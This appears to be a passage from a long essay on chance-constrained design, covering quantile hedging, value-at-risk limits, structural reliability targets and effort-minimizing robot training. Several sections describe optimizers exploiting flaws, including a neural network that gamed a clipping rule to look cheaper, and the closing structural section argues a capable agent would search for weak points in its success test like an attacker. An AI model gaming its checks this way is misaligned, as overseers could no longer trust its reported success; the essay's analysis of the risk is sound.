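A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share on a fixed date at a fixed price, the strike. If the strike is 100 and the share ends at 130, the seller owes the buyer 30. If the share ends below 100, the seller owes nothing. A hedge is a strategy of trading the share before that date, meant to produce the money owed. In the simplest market models, the seller has a perfect hedge, one that covers the payment whatever the share does. In many more realistic models, the only certain way to cover a call is to buy the share at the start.

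Some sellers can't or won't tie up that much capital. Föllmer and Leukert (1999), in *Quantile hedging*, found the least starting capital that covers the payment with probability 1 − ε. Success means that the hedge covers the payment, the cost is the starting capital, and ε is the permitted failure probability. Their solution also shows exactly where a cost minimizer puts its permitted failures, a question raised earlier by the ambulance service and its remote valley.

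### Dropping the expensive outcome

Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. Nine of them cost 1 each to cover, and the tenth costs 20, so covering all ten costs 29. If the required probability of success is 0.9, the seller may leave one outcome uncovered. The cheapest plan leaves the expensive outcome uncovered, which reduces the cost to 9. Leaving out any other outcome would reduce it only to 28.

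The cost of covering an outcome is the amount owed multiplied by today's price of a claim that pays 1 if that outcome happens. If interest is zero, these prices add up to 1 across all outcomes, so they behave like probabilities and form the pricing measure. They usually differ from the real probabilities because investors pay extra for money that arrives in a crash. In the example, each claim could cost 0.1, with the seller owing 10 in each of nine outcomes and 200 in the tenth.

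When outcomes have different probabilities, the seller should rank them by cost per unit of probability, cover the cheap ones and drop the rest. Föllmer and Leukert prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to design tests that catch as many real effects as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The argument is short. Let D be the set of outcomes that cost more than b per unit of probability, with b chosen so that D has probability exactly ε. Compare D with any other set the seller might drop, also with probability at most ε, and ignore the outcomes that the two sets share. What remains of D has at least as much probability as what remains of the other set. It also saves more than b per unit of probability, while the other set saves at most b. So no permitted set saves more than D. (The cut-off b is the price on success that the Mars planner searched for.)

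If the seller requires a success probability of 0.95, it has to cover all ten outcomes at a cost of 29, because covering nine gives only 0.9. Föllmer and Leukert instead count a partial payment as a partial success, so the seller can cover nine outcomes fully and half of the tenth for 19. This avoids a lottery but changes the meaning of success, since the buyer still receives full payment only 90 percent of the time.

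### A hedge that stops at a cut-off

The resulting hedge reproduces a knockout option, which pays the full amount in the covered outcomes and nothing in the dropped ones. Föllmer and Leukert also require that the hedge never be worth less than zero. Without that rule, the seller could cut its costs further by taking on debts that come due only in the dropped outcome. In the example, selling claims that pay 90 in the tenth outcome would raise 9 today, so the seller would need no capital of its own. It would still succeed with probability 0.9, but in the tenth outcome it would owe 290 instead of 200.

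For a call, the dropped outcomes are usually the highest share prices. Föllmer and Leukert calculate this in the Black–Scholes model, where the share price fluctuates randomly around a constant average growth rate. Their example is a ten-year call on a share that starts at 1, with a strike of 0.5, average growth of 50 percent a year and volatility of 100 percent. Few shares grow or fluctuate that much, so the table also includes results from their formulas for a one-year call with the strike at the starting price, growth of 3 percent and volatility of 20 percent. Capital is given as a fraction of the cost of a perfect hedge, and the cut-offs as multiples of the starting price.

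| Permitted failure probability | Capital, their example | Cut-off, their example | Capital, milder example | Cut-off, milder example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 1,570 | 94% | 1.61 |
| 5% | 49% | 182 | 76% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 33% | 58 | 59% | 1.31 |

Accepting a 1 percent chance of failure saves a quarter of the capital in one example but only 6 percent in a milder one. The saving is large when a few rare outcomes account for much of the cost.

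In the milder example with a 1 percent limit and a starting price of 100, a seller whose share ends at 160 owes 60 and has 60. If the share ends at 162, the seller owes 62 and has nothing. The hedge leaves the seller with nothing when the price rises most, which is when the seller owes the buyer most. The informed planner in Blau's example bought nothing when demand was high for the same reason.

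If the share's average growth rate exceeds the square of its volatility, the seller drops a middle band of prices instead of the highest ones. The payment grows with the share price, but when the share has a positive expected return, claims on very high prices are cheap for their probability. At high enough prices, this outweighs the larger payment. In ordinary cases this makes little practical difference. With growth of 8 percent, volatility of 20 percent and a 5 percent limit on the probability of failure, the band runs from about 148 to 310, and the share has almost no chance of ending above it.

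A put option pays more the further the share falls below the strike, so a seller who is allowed some failures leaves the deepest crashes uncovered. *Error analysis for the numerical approximation of the quantile hedging problem* (Bénézet, Nefzaoui-Blanchard and Pulido, 2026) considers a put that has about a 66 percent chance of expiring worthless. A seller who required only a 65 percent chance of covering the payout could therefore meet the requirement with no capital.

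### A network that exploited a rounding rule

Bénézet and colleagues trained a neural network to find cheap hedges. Their program tracks the hedge's target probability of success, which starts at p and changes as the market moves, but must still average p. In a test case where the seller always owes exactly 1, covering the payment with probability 0.8 has to cost 0.8. The trained network found a hedge that appeared to do it for 0.693.

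The program updated the figure in 30 random steps, and whenever a step took it above 1 or below 0, the program moved it back to the boundary. From 0.8, a large step passes 1 more often than it passes 0, so these corrections lower the average. Training rewarded lower cost, and the network appears to have learned to take large steps where the corrections reduced the cost. Its hedge cost less because the figure no longer averaged 0.8. When Bénézet and colleagues limited each step to a fraction of the distance to the nearer boundary, the cost was 0.7998. The same fix reduced the error for a more realistic put from 1.12 to 0.27, on a share priced at 100.

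Planned routes that cut corners between collision checks exploit a similar error in the calculated probability of success.

### Counting the size of a failure

Föllmer and Leukert criticized their own method because it considers the probability of a shortfall but not its size. It treats a shortfall of 1 and a shortfall of 1,000 as equal failures, so a seller who accepts failure in an outcome has no reason to set aside any money for it.

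Föllmer and Leukert addressed this problem in a second paper, *Efficient Hedging*, by minimizing the average shortfall, or the average of the shortfall raised to some power. Higher powers give large shortfalls more weight. Their example is a three-month call with a strike of 110 on a share priced at 100. A perfect hedge costs 2.5, but the seller has only 1. The figures below follow from their formulas.

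| What the seller minimizes | Payments the hedge covers | Probability of full cover | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a shortfall | All of it, if the share ends below 124 | 91% | 1.97 | no limit |
| Average shortfall | All of it, if the share ends above 129 | 77% | 1.78 | 19 |
| Largest shortfall | Everything beyond the first 9 | 72% | 1.82 | 9 |

(The probabilities include the 72 percent of cases in which the share ends below 110 and the seller owes nothing.)

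Minimizing the average shortfall reverses the hedge, so it covers the highest share prices and drops the moderate ones. An outcome where the seller owes twice as much costs twice as much to cover, but covering it also prevents twice the shortfall, so the size of the payment no longer affects the ranking. The ranking depends instead on the price of a claim on each outcome relative to the outcome's probability, and that ratio is low for high share prices.

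As the power increases, the hedges approach the one in the last row, which amounts to a call with a strike of 119 instead of 110. As the power falls from 1 towards 0, they approach the hedge in the first row. Powers below 1 describe someone who likes risk, so in Föllmer and Leukert's scheme a seller who cares only about the probability of success behaves like an extreme risk-taker.

The differences in average shortfall are modest, and a seller might reasonably prefer the first row if any shortfall means bankruptcy. For most sellers, though, capping an otherwise unlimited shortfall at 9 seems worth losing 19 percentage points of reliability.

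A designer who wants to keep the probability requirement can add a separate limit on the size of failures. In the ten-outcome example, suppose the seller must succeed with probability 0.9 and never fall short by more than 150. The seller then needs 50 in the tenth outcome, which adds 5 to the cost. The total is 14, compared with 9 without the limit and 29 for covering every outcome in full.

The planning literature has a similar tool, the integrated chance constraint, which limits the average size of a shortage. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) explains that the name comes from integrating the probability that the shortage exceeds s over every size s. *ON Integrated Chance Constraints in ALM for Pension Funds* (2015) recommends the constraint for pension funds, where an employer may have to make up a deficit and needs to know how large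 it could be. The integrated constraint is also easier to compute with than an ordinary chance constraint, because the planner doesn't have to choose which scenarios may fail.

### Investors with a value-at-risk limit

Banks often limit their value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a set probability, such as 1 percent. From 1998, regulators let large banks use this measure to decide how much capital to hold. A limit on value at risk is a chance constraint because it requires the investor's wealth to stay above a floor with at least a given probability.

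Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), asked how an investor who maximizes expected utility would behave under such a limit. The investor protects its wealth in moderately bad markets and leaves the worst ones uninsured, because they are the most expensive to insure against. The uninsured markets have a total probability of exactly 1 percent, or whatever the limit permits.

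With the values that Basak and Shapiro use in their charts, an investor starts with 1 and must finish the year with at least 0.90 in 99 percent of cases. In the other 1 percent, the investor finishes with less than 0.40, and never with an amount between 0.40 and 0.90. An investor with the same preferences but no such requirement would have up to 0.45 in those cases. The requirement makes the worst losses larger because the investor pays for protection in moderate markets partly with money it would otherwise have had in terrible ones. If the market nears the level below which the investor would miss 0.90, the investor may also hold more shares than it would without the requirement, since only a recovery can bring it back to 0.90.

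Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the present value of losses below the floor instead. In the same example, with that value capped at 0.01, the investor has up to 0.74 in the worst 1 percent of cases, and wealth in good markets is only about 1 percent lower than under the value-at-risk limit. Across all the settings they tried, losses in the worst markets under the value-at-risk limit were 1 to 10 percent larger than with no limit, but often two to ten times as large as under their alternative. The value-at-risk limit therefore adds little harm, and the bigger problem is how little it protects the investor when protection matters most.

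Other researchers dispute how far this applies in practice. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* attributes the worrying results to static or dynamically inconsistent models, and finds that the results disappear in a dynamically consistent one. If a risk manager continually recalculates the risk, assuming current holdings stay fixed, the limit acts roughly like a cap on the size of the position. However, Basak and Shapiro report that their main pattern still appears when they apply the constraint repeatedly, so the answer seems to depend on how the manager recalculates. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that sudden price jumps also reduce the problem, but that an investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the limit.

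### When a limit on average losses fails too

Limiting the size of failures works less well on traders who don't mind extreme losses, for example because the most they can lose is their job. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) argue that limits on value at risk or expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent) don't restrain such traders.

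Suppose that a crash has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that frightened investors pay 0.01 today for a claim that pays 1 if it happens. A trader sells 100 of these claims and keeps the proceeds of 1 in cash. The trader gains 1 if there is no crash and loses 99 if there is one. The worst 1 percent of cases consists of the crash and a much larger group of cases with a gain of 1, and the two cancel exactly:

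0.0001 × (−99) + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.

The trade costs nothing and has an expected shortfall of zero, so the trader can make it a million times larger without breaking any limit on expected shortfall. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, show that trades like this exist in the Black–Scholes model whenever the share's expected return differs from the interest rate. Such trades are unrealistic in a simple market of normally distributed assets. For real options on the S&P 500 share index, whether they existed depended heavily on the probability model, and some reasonable models allowed them.

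*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) finds that checking the limit continuously restrains a trader who can buy and sell only the underlying shares, provided the limit is strict enough. A trader with access to options can still get around the limit by repeatedly replacing one risky option with another.

As a remedy, Armstrong and Brigo support weighting large losses more than proportionally, for instance by squaring them. A crash trade ten times larger then has a hundred times the measured risk, so the trader soon reaches the limit.

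## Buildings and bridges designed to a target reliability

Reliability-based design optimization is structural engineers' version of chance-constrained design. They minimize the weight or cost of a structure while keeping its probability of failure below a target. Collapses are too rare to check that probability by counting them, so engineers calculate it from a model, and the cheapest design is usually the weakest one that meets the target according to that model.

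### Load, resistance and the reliability index

Let R be a beam's resistance, the greatest load it can carry, and let S be the greatest load it will meet during its life. The beam fails if

g = R − S

is negative. Engineers call the boundary g = 0 the limit state. Neither R nor S is known exactly, because steel and timber vary in strength and nobody can predict the worst storm of the next 50 years.

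If R and S are independent and normally distributed, g is normal too. The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the mean of g and zero:

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²), and P(failure) = Φ(−β).

This is the z of the heating oil example, with two random quantities instead of one.

Suppose the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation of the resistance is 10 percent of its mean m, and the target is β = 3.8. The engineer needs

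(m − 100) / √((0.1m)² + 20²) = 3.8,

which gives a mean resistance of about 210. The beam then fails in one lifetime out of 13,800. Since a stronger beam costs more, a cost minimizer chooses 210 and the constraint is binding.

### Finding the likeliest way to fail

For a real bridge, g may come from a large computer model with dozens of random inputs, few of them normal. The first-order reliability method estimates β in four steps:

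1. Convert every random input into a standard normal variable, so that the average structure under average load sits at the origin.
2. Search for the point on the limit state that is closest to the origin. This is the likeliest combination of inputs that causes failure.
3. Take its distance from the origin as β.
4. Treat the limit state as flat at that point, so that the probability of failure is Φ(−β).

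At the closest point in the example, resistance is 2.75 standard deviations below its mean and load is 2.62 above its mean, so both equal 152. This point is 3.8 from the origin. The method is exact here because the limit state is a straight line.

*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) lists problems that can arise in other cases. The search may not settle on any point, it may settle on a point that isn't the closest, or the limit state may be too curved for step 4. Engineers notice the first problem but can miss the other two. Random simulation avoids these problems, but if one run in 13,800 ends in failure, it takes about 138,000 runs of the model to see ten failures.

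### A search inside a search

An optimizer has to repeat this search for every design it considers. Streicher and Rackwitz (2002), in *Structural optimization*, describe the usual two-level approach, with the design chosen on one level and its reliability calculated on the other. Most of the computing time goes into the reliability calculations.

The direct approach calculates β for each design and compares it with the target. The performance measure approach finds the lowest value of g among the points whose distance from the origin equals the target β, and accepts the design if that value isn't negative. This search is easier because the distance is fixed. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) reports that, on a standard car-crash problem with ten constraints, the direct approach needed 26,984 evaluations and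 the performance measure approach needed 3,324.

Other methods avoid nesting the searches. *Reliability based-design optimization using the directional bat algorithm* (2018) describes sequential optimization and reliability assessment as the most promising of those that separate them completely. The optimizer first finds the cheapest design for fixed inputs, then runs one reliability search on it, and uses the dangerous inputs from that search as the fixed inputs for the next round. For the beam, the rounds go as follows:

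| Round | Load to design for | Resistance, as a fraction of its mean | Mean resistance chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 168 | 0.83 | 202.4 |
| 3 | 153.4 | 0.73 | 210.25 |
| 4 | 152.4 | 0.72 | 210.28 |

The first design ignores uncertainty and would fail half the time, but the third is already within 0.02 percent of the answer.

### Where the targets come from

The usual target in the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, is β = 3.8 over 50 years. Vrouwenvelder gives 4.3 (a failure probability of about 1 in 117,000) for structures whose failure would have severe consequences and 3.3 (about 1 in 2,100) for those where the consequences would be mild. A second generation of the standards is now replacing the first, which BSI, the British standards body, will withdraw in March 2028. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical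 design’*, reports that 3.8 remains the central reference value and that national authorities set the target.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, sets its targets by the cost of safety as well as the consequences of failure. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives these values of β for a single year:

| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
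|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

For example, the failure of a farm building has minor consequences, that of an office or block of flats moderate ones, and that of a hospital or main bridge large ones. According to *Target Reliability II* (Köhler, 2025), the international standard ISO 2394 uses the same table. For the most common case, the target is a yearly β of 4.2, or roughly one failure in 100,000 years. If years were independent, this would amount to a β of only about 3.2 over 50 years, making the committee's target looser than the Eurocode's. The difference is smaller in practice because a weak beam is weak every year, so its yearly risks overlap.

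The table goes back to work by Rüdiger Rackwitz, who argued in *Optimization* (2000) that cost optimization should be the basis of design codes. In the simplest version, which Vrouwenvelder describes, the engineer minimizes

building cost + P(failure) × cost of failure.

This is the rule of a priced agent, and the target β is whatever reliability it produces. If each unit of the beam's mean resistance costs 1, the results are:

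| Cost of a collapse | Best mean resistance | β |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 187 | 3.2 |
| 137,000 | 210 | 3.8 |
| 1,370,000 | 233 | 4.3 |

An engineer who insists on a β of 3.8 is therefore acting as if a collapse cost about 650 times as much as the beam. A tenfold error in that figure changes the resistance by only 23 units, so the method is more usable than it sounds. If steel became ten times as expensive, the best β would fall from 3.8 to 3.2, but the Eurocode target, like the heating oil company's fixed requirement, would not change. Vrouwenvelder notes that this contradicts the theory, and in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* he observes that most codes don't explicitly consider the cost of safety.

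Köhler argues that converting a price into a required probability is useful because engineers can apply one target to a whole class of structures without working out the costs and consequences of each. The target is then right for the class on average but somewhat wrong for most structures in it.

A larger difficulty in setting a target reliability is that collapses kill people. Köhler sets a separate minimum for spending on safety, based on how much a society is willing to pay to prevent a death. Vrouwenvelder adds that there may be ethical or legal reasons for an absolute limit on the yearly risk to life. According to the National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, in practice committees often set targets by judgment, and nobody knows exactly what failure rate society accepts.

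### Safety factors

Few engineers calculate β for an ordinary building. They multiply the loads and divide the strengths by safety factors, then check that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. In the beam example, multiplying the average load by 1.52 and dividing the average resistance by 1.38 both give 152, so these factors reproduce the design with β = 3.8. The Eurocode's factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable loads such as wind and snow, though engineers may apply them to cautious estimates of the loads instead of averages.

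One set of factors can't give every structure the same reliability. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, applied the rules to 810 typical design cases. With the strictest of the three permitted ways to combine loads, the average β was 3.74, close to the target, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. An optimizer that minimizes cost and can choose materials and shapes will tend to favour cases where the rules require too little safety, because those designs cost less for the same nominal reliability.

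Köhler and colleagues then optimized the factors to bring every case closer to the target, which nearly halved the spread. The factor for snow rose to 2.35, and the factor for permanent loads fell to 1.19. The people responsible for the Eurocodes were wary of such a change. Formichi quotes a warning from the European Commission's background report, *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues), that the theory is open to question, that the existing factors have no bad record urgently needing correction, and that the economic effects could be large. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion as still under way.

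This caution seems sensible to me even if it wastes some material, because the calculated β depends on assumptions that experience has tested less thoroughly than it has tested the factors.

### When the load model is wrong

Suppose the beam's load actually has a standard deviation of 30 instead of 20. The engineer still builds a beam with a mean resistance of 210, but its β is about 3.0. In the last row of the table, the standard deviation is still 20 and only the shape of the distribution changes, to the Gumbel distribution that Köhler and colleagues assume for wind and snow. The Gumbel distribution's upper tail thins out more slowly.

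| True load, with mean 100 | Probability of failure at 210 | Compared with the target | Resistance that would meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, deviation 20 | 1 in 13,800 | 1 | 210 |
| Normal, deviation 30 | 1 in 770 | 18 times | 248 |
| Gumbel, deviation 20 | 1 in 850 | 16 times | 262 |

Assuming the wrong shape for the load distribution does nearly as much harm as underestimating its standard deviation by a third, and it is harder to detect. Fifty measurements of the load would include on average about one value above 152 if the distribution is Gumbel and 0.2 if it is normal, so the engineer could easily see none in either case.

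Overestimates and underestimates of the standard deviation don't cancel out in the probability of failure. If the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 15 or 25, the engineer's estimate of 20 is right on average, but the average probability of failure is 2.6 times the target. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) studies this kind of uncertainty, which comes from limited data, and calculates the extra margin a design needs to reach its target with a chosen level of confidence.

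A beam with spare strength is less sensitive to errors in the assumed load deviation. If an engineer had chosen a mean resistance of 250 for another reason, such as to use a standard beam size, the beam would still meet the target with a load deviation of 30. Minimizing cost removes that reserve because, under the model's assumptions, the beam meets the target without it.

Design standards often contain unplanned safety margins. Köhler and colleagues assume that steel beams are on average 15 percent stronger in bending than the design formula predicts, and aluminium beams 27 percent stronger. A cost minimizer would use a more accurate formula to build weaker beams.

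Engineers deal with uncertain tails partly by agreeing on which distributions to use. JCSS publishes standard ones for loads and materials, so that two engineers who calculate β for the same beam get comparable answers. JCSS's *Probabilistic Model Code* treats its probabilities as degrees of belief that are at best good estimates of real frequencies. A target β of 3.8 is therefore meaningful mainly together with the distributions used to set it.

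### Structures that fail in every way at once

Minimizing weight can also make the structure more fragile. A long column made of light bars can buckle as a whole by bowing sideways, or the individual bars along its edges can buckle between their joints. A designer who minimizes weight removes material wherever there is strength to spare, until both kinds of buckling happen at the same load.

This is the best design for a perfectly straight column. A real column is slightly bent, and the bend puts extra compression on the bars on the inside of the curve. Those bars start to buckle, the column loses stiffness, and it bends further. In *Erosion of Optimum Designs by Compound Branching Phenomena* (1973), Thompson and Supple found that designing for simultaneous buckling can make a structure so sensitive to small flaws that it loses much of the strength that made it look optimal.

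Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, explains that such a column is sensitive to flaws because the two kinds of buckling interact; neither causes the sensitivity by itself. The effect is especially strong when their critical loads coincide. Byskov adds that early analyses exaggerated the loss of strength, and that the design with coinciding loads may still be the best available even with that loss. In that case, the optimization has produced a good shape but badly overestimated how much it can carry.

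Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, give an example small enough to calculate by hand. A square column stands fixed at its base, and a naive optimizer sizes it so that it would buckle and be crushed at exactly the design load. Their simplest equation gives the following results for a column 20 times as tall as it is wide:

| Lean of the column | Load at which it fails, as a share of the design load |
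|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1 mm per metre | 95% |
| 1 mm per metre | 80% |
| 5 mm per metre | 55% |

Small flaws weaken a column more, relative to their size, than large ones do, so careful workmanship helps less than one would hope. Reducing the lean to a fiftieth, from 5 mm to 0.1 mm per metre, still leaves the column 5 percent weaker than a perfectly upright one.

Kouhia and colleagues respond by minimizing the column's sensitivity to flaws along with its cost. The resulting column is safer because it is thicker and made of weaker material, but the optimizer still always pushes the material's strength to the lowest value they allow.

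Requiring a higher buckling load doesn't control how sensitive a structure is to flaws, as Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) point out in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*. They add limits on how the load a structure can carry changes just after it begins to buckle, which excludes designs that lose strength suddenly. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures* instead includes the flaws in the probability model, as random deviations in the shape of a column, and finds that they significantly change the best design.

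Designing a structure so that several kinds of failure occur at the same load lowers its reliability even when they don't interact. Peek and Triantafyllidis (1992), in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, note that optimal trusses often have many members that buckle at the same load. If ten members each have a β of 3.8 and fail independently, and losing any one of them brings the truss down, the β of the whole truss is only about 3.2. JCSS therefore asks for higher reliability in structures with several equally important ways to fail, the kind of structure that optimizers tend to produce.

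### Human error and robustness

Most collapses have causes that the calculation leaves out. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of more than 200 publications, reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error, such as a mistake in the drawings or a missing bolt. If human error causes 80 percent of collapses, halving the calculated probability of failure prevents at most about one collapse in ten, plus any caused by human error that the extra strength prevents.

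Ren and colleagues criticize the label "design error" because investigators often stop once they have found one and don't ask what led a competent engineer to make it. One of their examples is a project that budgets too little for checking the design, so mistakes reach the finished building. A cost minimizer would underfund checking by itself, because checking costs money and doesn't change the calculated probability of failure.

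Larger safety factors give some protection, since a beam with extra strength may survive a mistake. But they don't affect how often people make mistakes or how serious they are, and Ren and colleagues cite an earlier judgment that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". The new Eurocode explicitly makes no allowance for gross errors, which it covers through separate guidance on the quality of design and construction, independent checking, and inspection during the work. The JCSS targets are also set on the assumption that such measures are in place, and apply to structures as designed, not as built.

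Engineers can continue inspecting a structure after construction and, as Vrouwenvelder describes, use the results to update β, which may rise or fall. A crack may lower β because it weakens the beam and may also mean that the loads are heavier than assumed.

Robustness rules protect against events that nobody included in the model. In 1968, a gas explosion in a flat at Ronan Point, a tower block in London, caused one corner of the building to collapse. *Progressive collapse risk analysis* (Kokot and Solomos, 2012) dates engineers' interest in this kind of spreading failure to that accident. Under the new Eurocode, the damage from an unforeseen event should not be out of proportion to the event. An engineer can achieve this by tying the parts of a building together, or by making sure the floors can stand if one column fails.

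The rule works like the separate limits on the size of a hedger's losses. It needs no estimate of how often gas explodes, which is an advantage when that estimate would be little more than a guess. But it adds a cost that is hard to justify by calculation, and the Eurocode assumes that most structures designed to its ordinary rules are already robust enough. Vrouwenvelder suggests that estimating the pattern and probability of the first damage could bring robustness back into the optimization. That would save material, but the protection would again depend on the estimates.

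### Beams, optimizers and agents

Structural engineering offers some support for building success-constrained agents. Engineers have worked with explicit reliability targets for decades, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that the Eurocode's safety rules have led to higher failure rates. But engineers also follow rules for robustness and checking, which they may not relax to lower the cost, and they were reluctant to replace old safety factors with optimized ones. The good record reflects all of these practices together, so it is weak evidence of how safe an agent would be with only a required probability and a cost to minimize.

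The optimizer that sizes a beam, unlike the beam itself, in effect exploits errors in the model that predicts the beam's strength, because it keeps whatever design the model rates as cheap and safe enough. Suppose the target β is 3.8 and some cheap designs have a true β of 3.3, so they fail nearly seven times as often as the target permits. Suppose also that the model's estimates of β have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. An engineer who checks one such design has about a 5 percent chance that it passes. An optimizer that tries 100 of them, with independent errors, has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that passes.

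Errors that depend on the design can be worse than random ones. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) optimizes a stiffened cylinder and includes the two flaw shapes that are most dangerous for the initial design. Other shapes may become more dangerous as the optimizer changes the cylinder, and the model would not include them. The paper recommends that a finer study update the flaws at each step.

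Once the optimizer has finished, someone else can check its design with a different model before anyone pours concrete. The beam does not change in response to the check. An agent that both plans and acts can be checked this way only if it stops after planning and shows the checker the whole plan before acting.

Structural reliability theory also has little to offer when something is trying to cause the failure. Vrouwenvelder leaves out vandalism and terrorist attacks because the attacker usually aims for a load greater than the resistance, which makes such loads extremely difficult to model. JCSS's *The Robustness Requirement* excludes terrorism and war on the grounds that a suitable attack can defeat any design. The probability distribution of wind and snow loads doesn't depend on where a beam is weak. A capable agent looking for the easiest way to satisfy its success test would be more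 like an attacker, since it would be searching for the places where the test is weak.

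## Robots trained to succeed with little effort

Engineers have better equations for the strength of a beam than for the movement of a two-legged robot on rough ground, so researchers often train such robots by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy to earn more total reward. If the reward depends only on the task, the trained robot tends to run its motors at full power. Some researchers have therefore required a level of success and minimized effort instead. The robot must then also learn from experience how well it is likely to do, which an engineer could calculate for a beam.

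### Why reward alone leads to full power

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain the full power with a result from control theory. Suppose that a motor can apply any force a between −1 (full reverse) and 1 (full forward), and that the force changes the robot's motion in proportion to its size. Let k be the future reward that a unit of forward force brings at this moment. The best force maximizes

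k × a − (cost of a).

If there is no penalty on force, this expression is linear in a, so the best force is always at one end of its range, however small k is. The table shows the best force for three kinds of penalty.

| Future reward per unit of force, k | No cost | Cost equal to the force | Cost equal to the force squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
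| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bang-bang control switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other. A penalty proportional to the size of the force adds only a third setting, zero force, while a penalty proportional to its square produces intermediate forces.

Seyde and colleagues trained simulated robots that could choose only full forward or full reverse for each motor. On most tasks these did about as well as robots that could choose any force, and the unrestricted robots mostly chose the extremes anyway. Running motors at these extremes does no damage in a simulator, but on a real machine it wastes energy and wears out the parts.

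### Penalties that are hard to set

The usual way to limit a robot's effort is to subtract a penalty, α times the effort, from the reward. The robot then trades success against effort at a rate set by α. The designer has to find the right α by trial and error, and each trial takes hours or days of training.

Too large a penalty can prevent learning. When Seyde and colleagues gave reward only for getting close to the goal and also penalized force, the unrestricted robots learned to save effort and never discovered the reward. The robots restricted to full power solved the same tasks, because they had no way to save effort. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with a walking humanoid 70 cm tall. They tried penalties from 0.001 to 0.1. The small ones hardly reduced its energy use, and the large ones made it fall over.

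### A floor under the reward

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, took a different approach at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their robots

minimize E[effort], subject to E[reward] ≥ a fixed bound.

As in the Mars planner, a multiplier λ combines the two parts into one score. The Mars planner solved the whole problem again for each λ it tried, which would take far too long here, so the program adjusts λ during training:

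1. The robot acts, and the program records the states, actions, rewards and effort.
2. A neural network uses these records to estimate the future reward and the future effort that follow each action.
3. If the estimated reward is below the bound, the program raises λ. Otherwise it lowers λ.
4. The program shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of λ × reward − effort, and returns to step 1.

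Girstl and colleagues use a similar rule to enforce a limit on cost. They describe this kind of rule as a proportional controller because each change is proportional to the error. If the controller changes λ by 10 for each metre per second of error, it raises λ by 2 when the robot is 0.2 m/s too slow and lowers it by 0.5 when the robot is 0.05 m/s too fast. Bohez and colleagues start with a large λ so that the robot learns the task first and saves effort later. This makes the robot less likely to get stuck doing nothing.

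The bound applies to expected reward, which equals the probability of success only if the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Most of the tasks give partial credit. A robot could meet a bound of 0.9 by receiving 0.9 in every run, or by receiving 1 in nine runs out of ten and falling over in the tenth, for a reward of 0.

### What the robots gave up

The table gives the average reward and effort on three simulated tasks, with a bound of 0.9. The original penalty is the one that came with the benchmark.

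| Task | Bound on reward | Reward only | Original penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | reward 0.96, effort 5.6 | 0.96, 37.2 | 0.95, 27.5 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.87, 21.6 | 0.95, 26.8 | 0.96, 29.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.89, 0.30 | 0.89, 1.92 | 0.90, 0.73 |

The standing humanoid used 80 percent less effort than with the original penalty and lost no reward. Training allowed its reward to drop to 0.9, but standing badly presumably saves no effort. The robot put its legs closer together, which reduces the force it needs. A robot with a narrow stance is usually easier to knock over, and neither the reward nor the effort measured that.

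The constraint was binding for the walking humanoid. Walking more slowly takes less effort, so the robot slowed down until its average reward in the second half of each run was 0.903. (The averages in the table are lower because they include the start of each run.) A designer who wanted brisk walking and chose 0.9 as a safe minimum would have gotten a slower walk than they wanted.

Bohez and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground, where the reward was its forward speed and the cost was its electrical power. The power figures include a charge for legs that hit the body. With a target of 0.5 m/s, the results were:

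| Method | Speed relative to target | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.003 | −0.50 m/s | 61 W |
| Penalty 0.001 | +0.13 m/s | 251 W |
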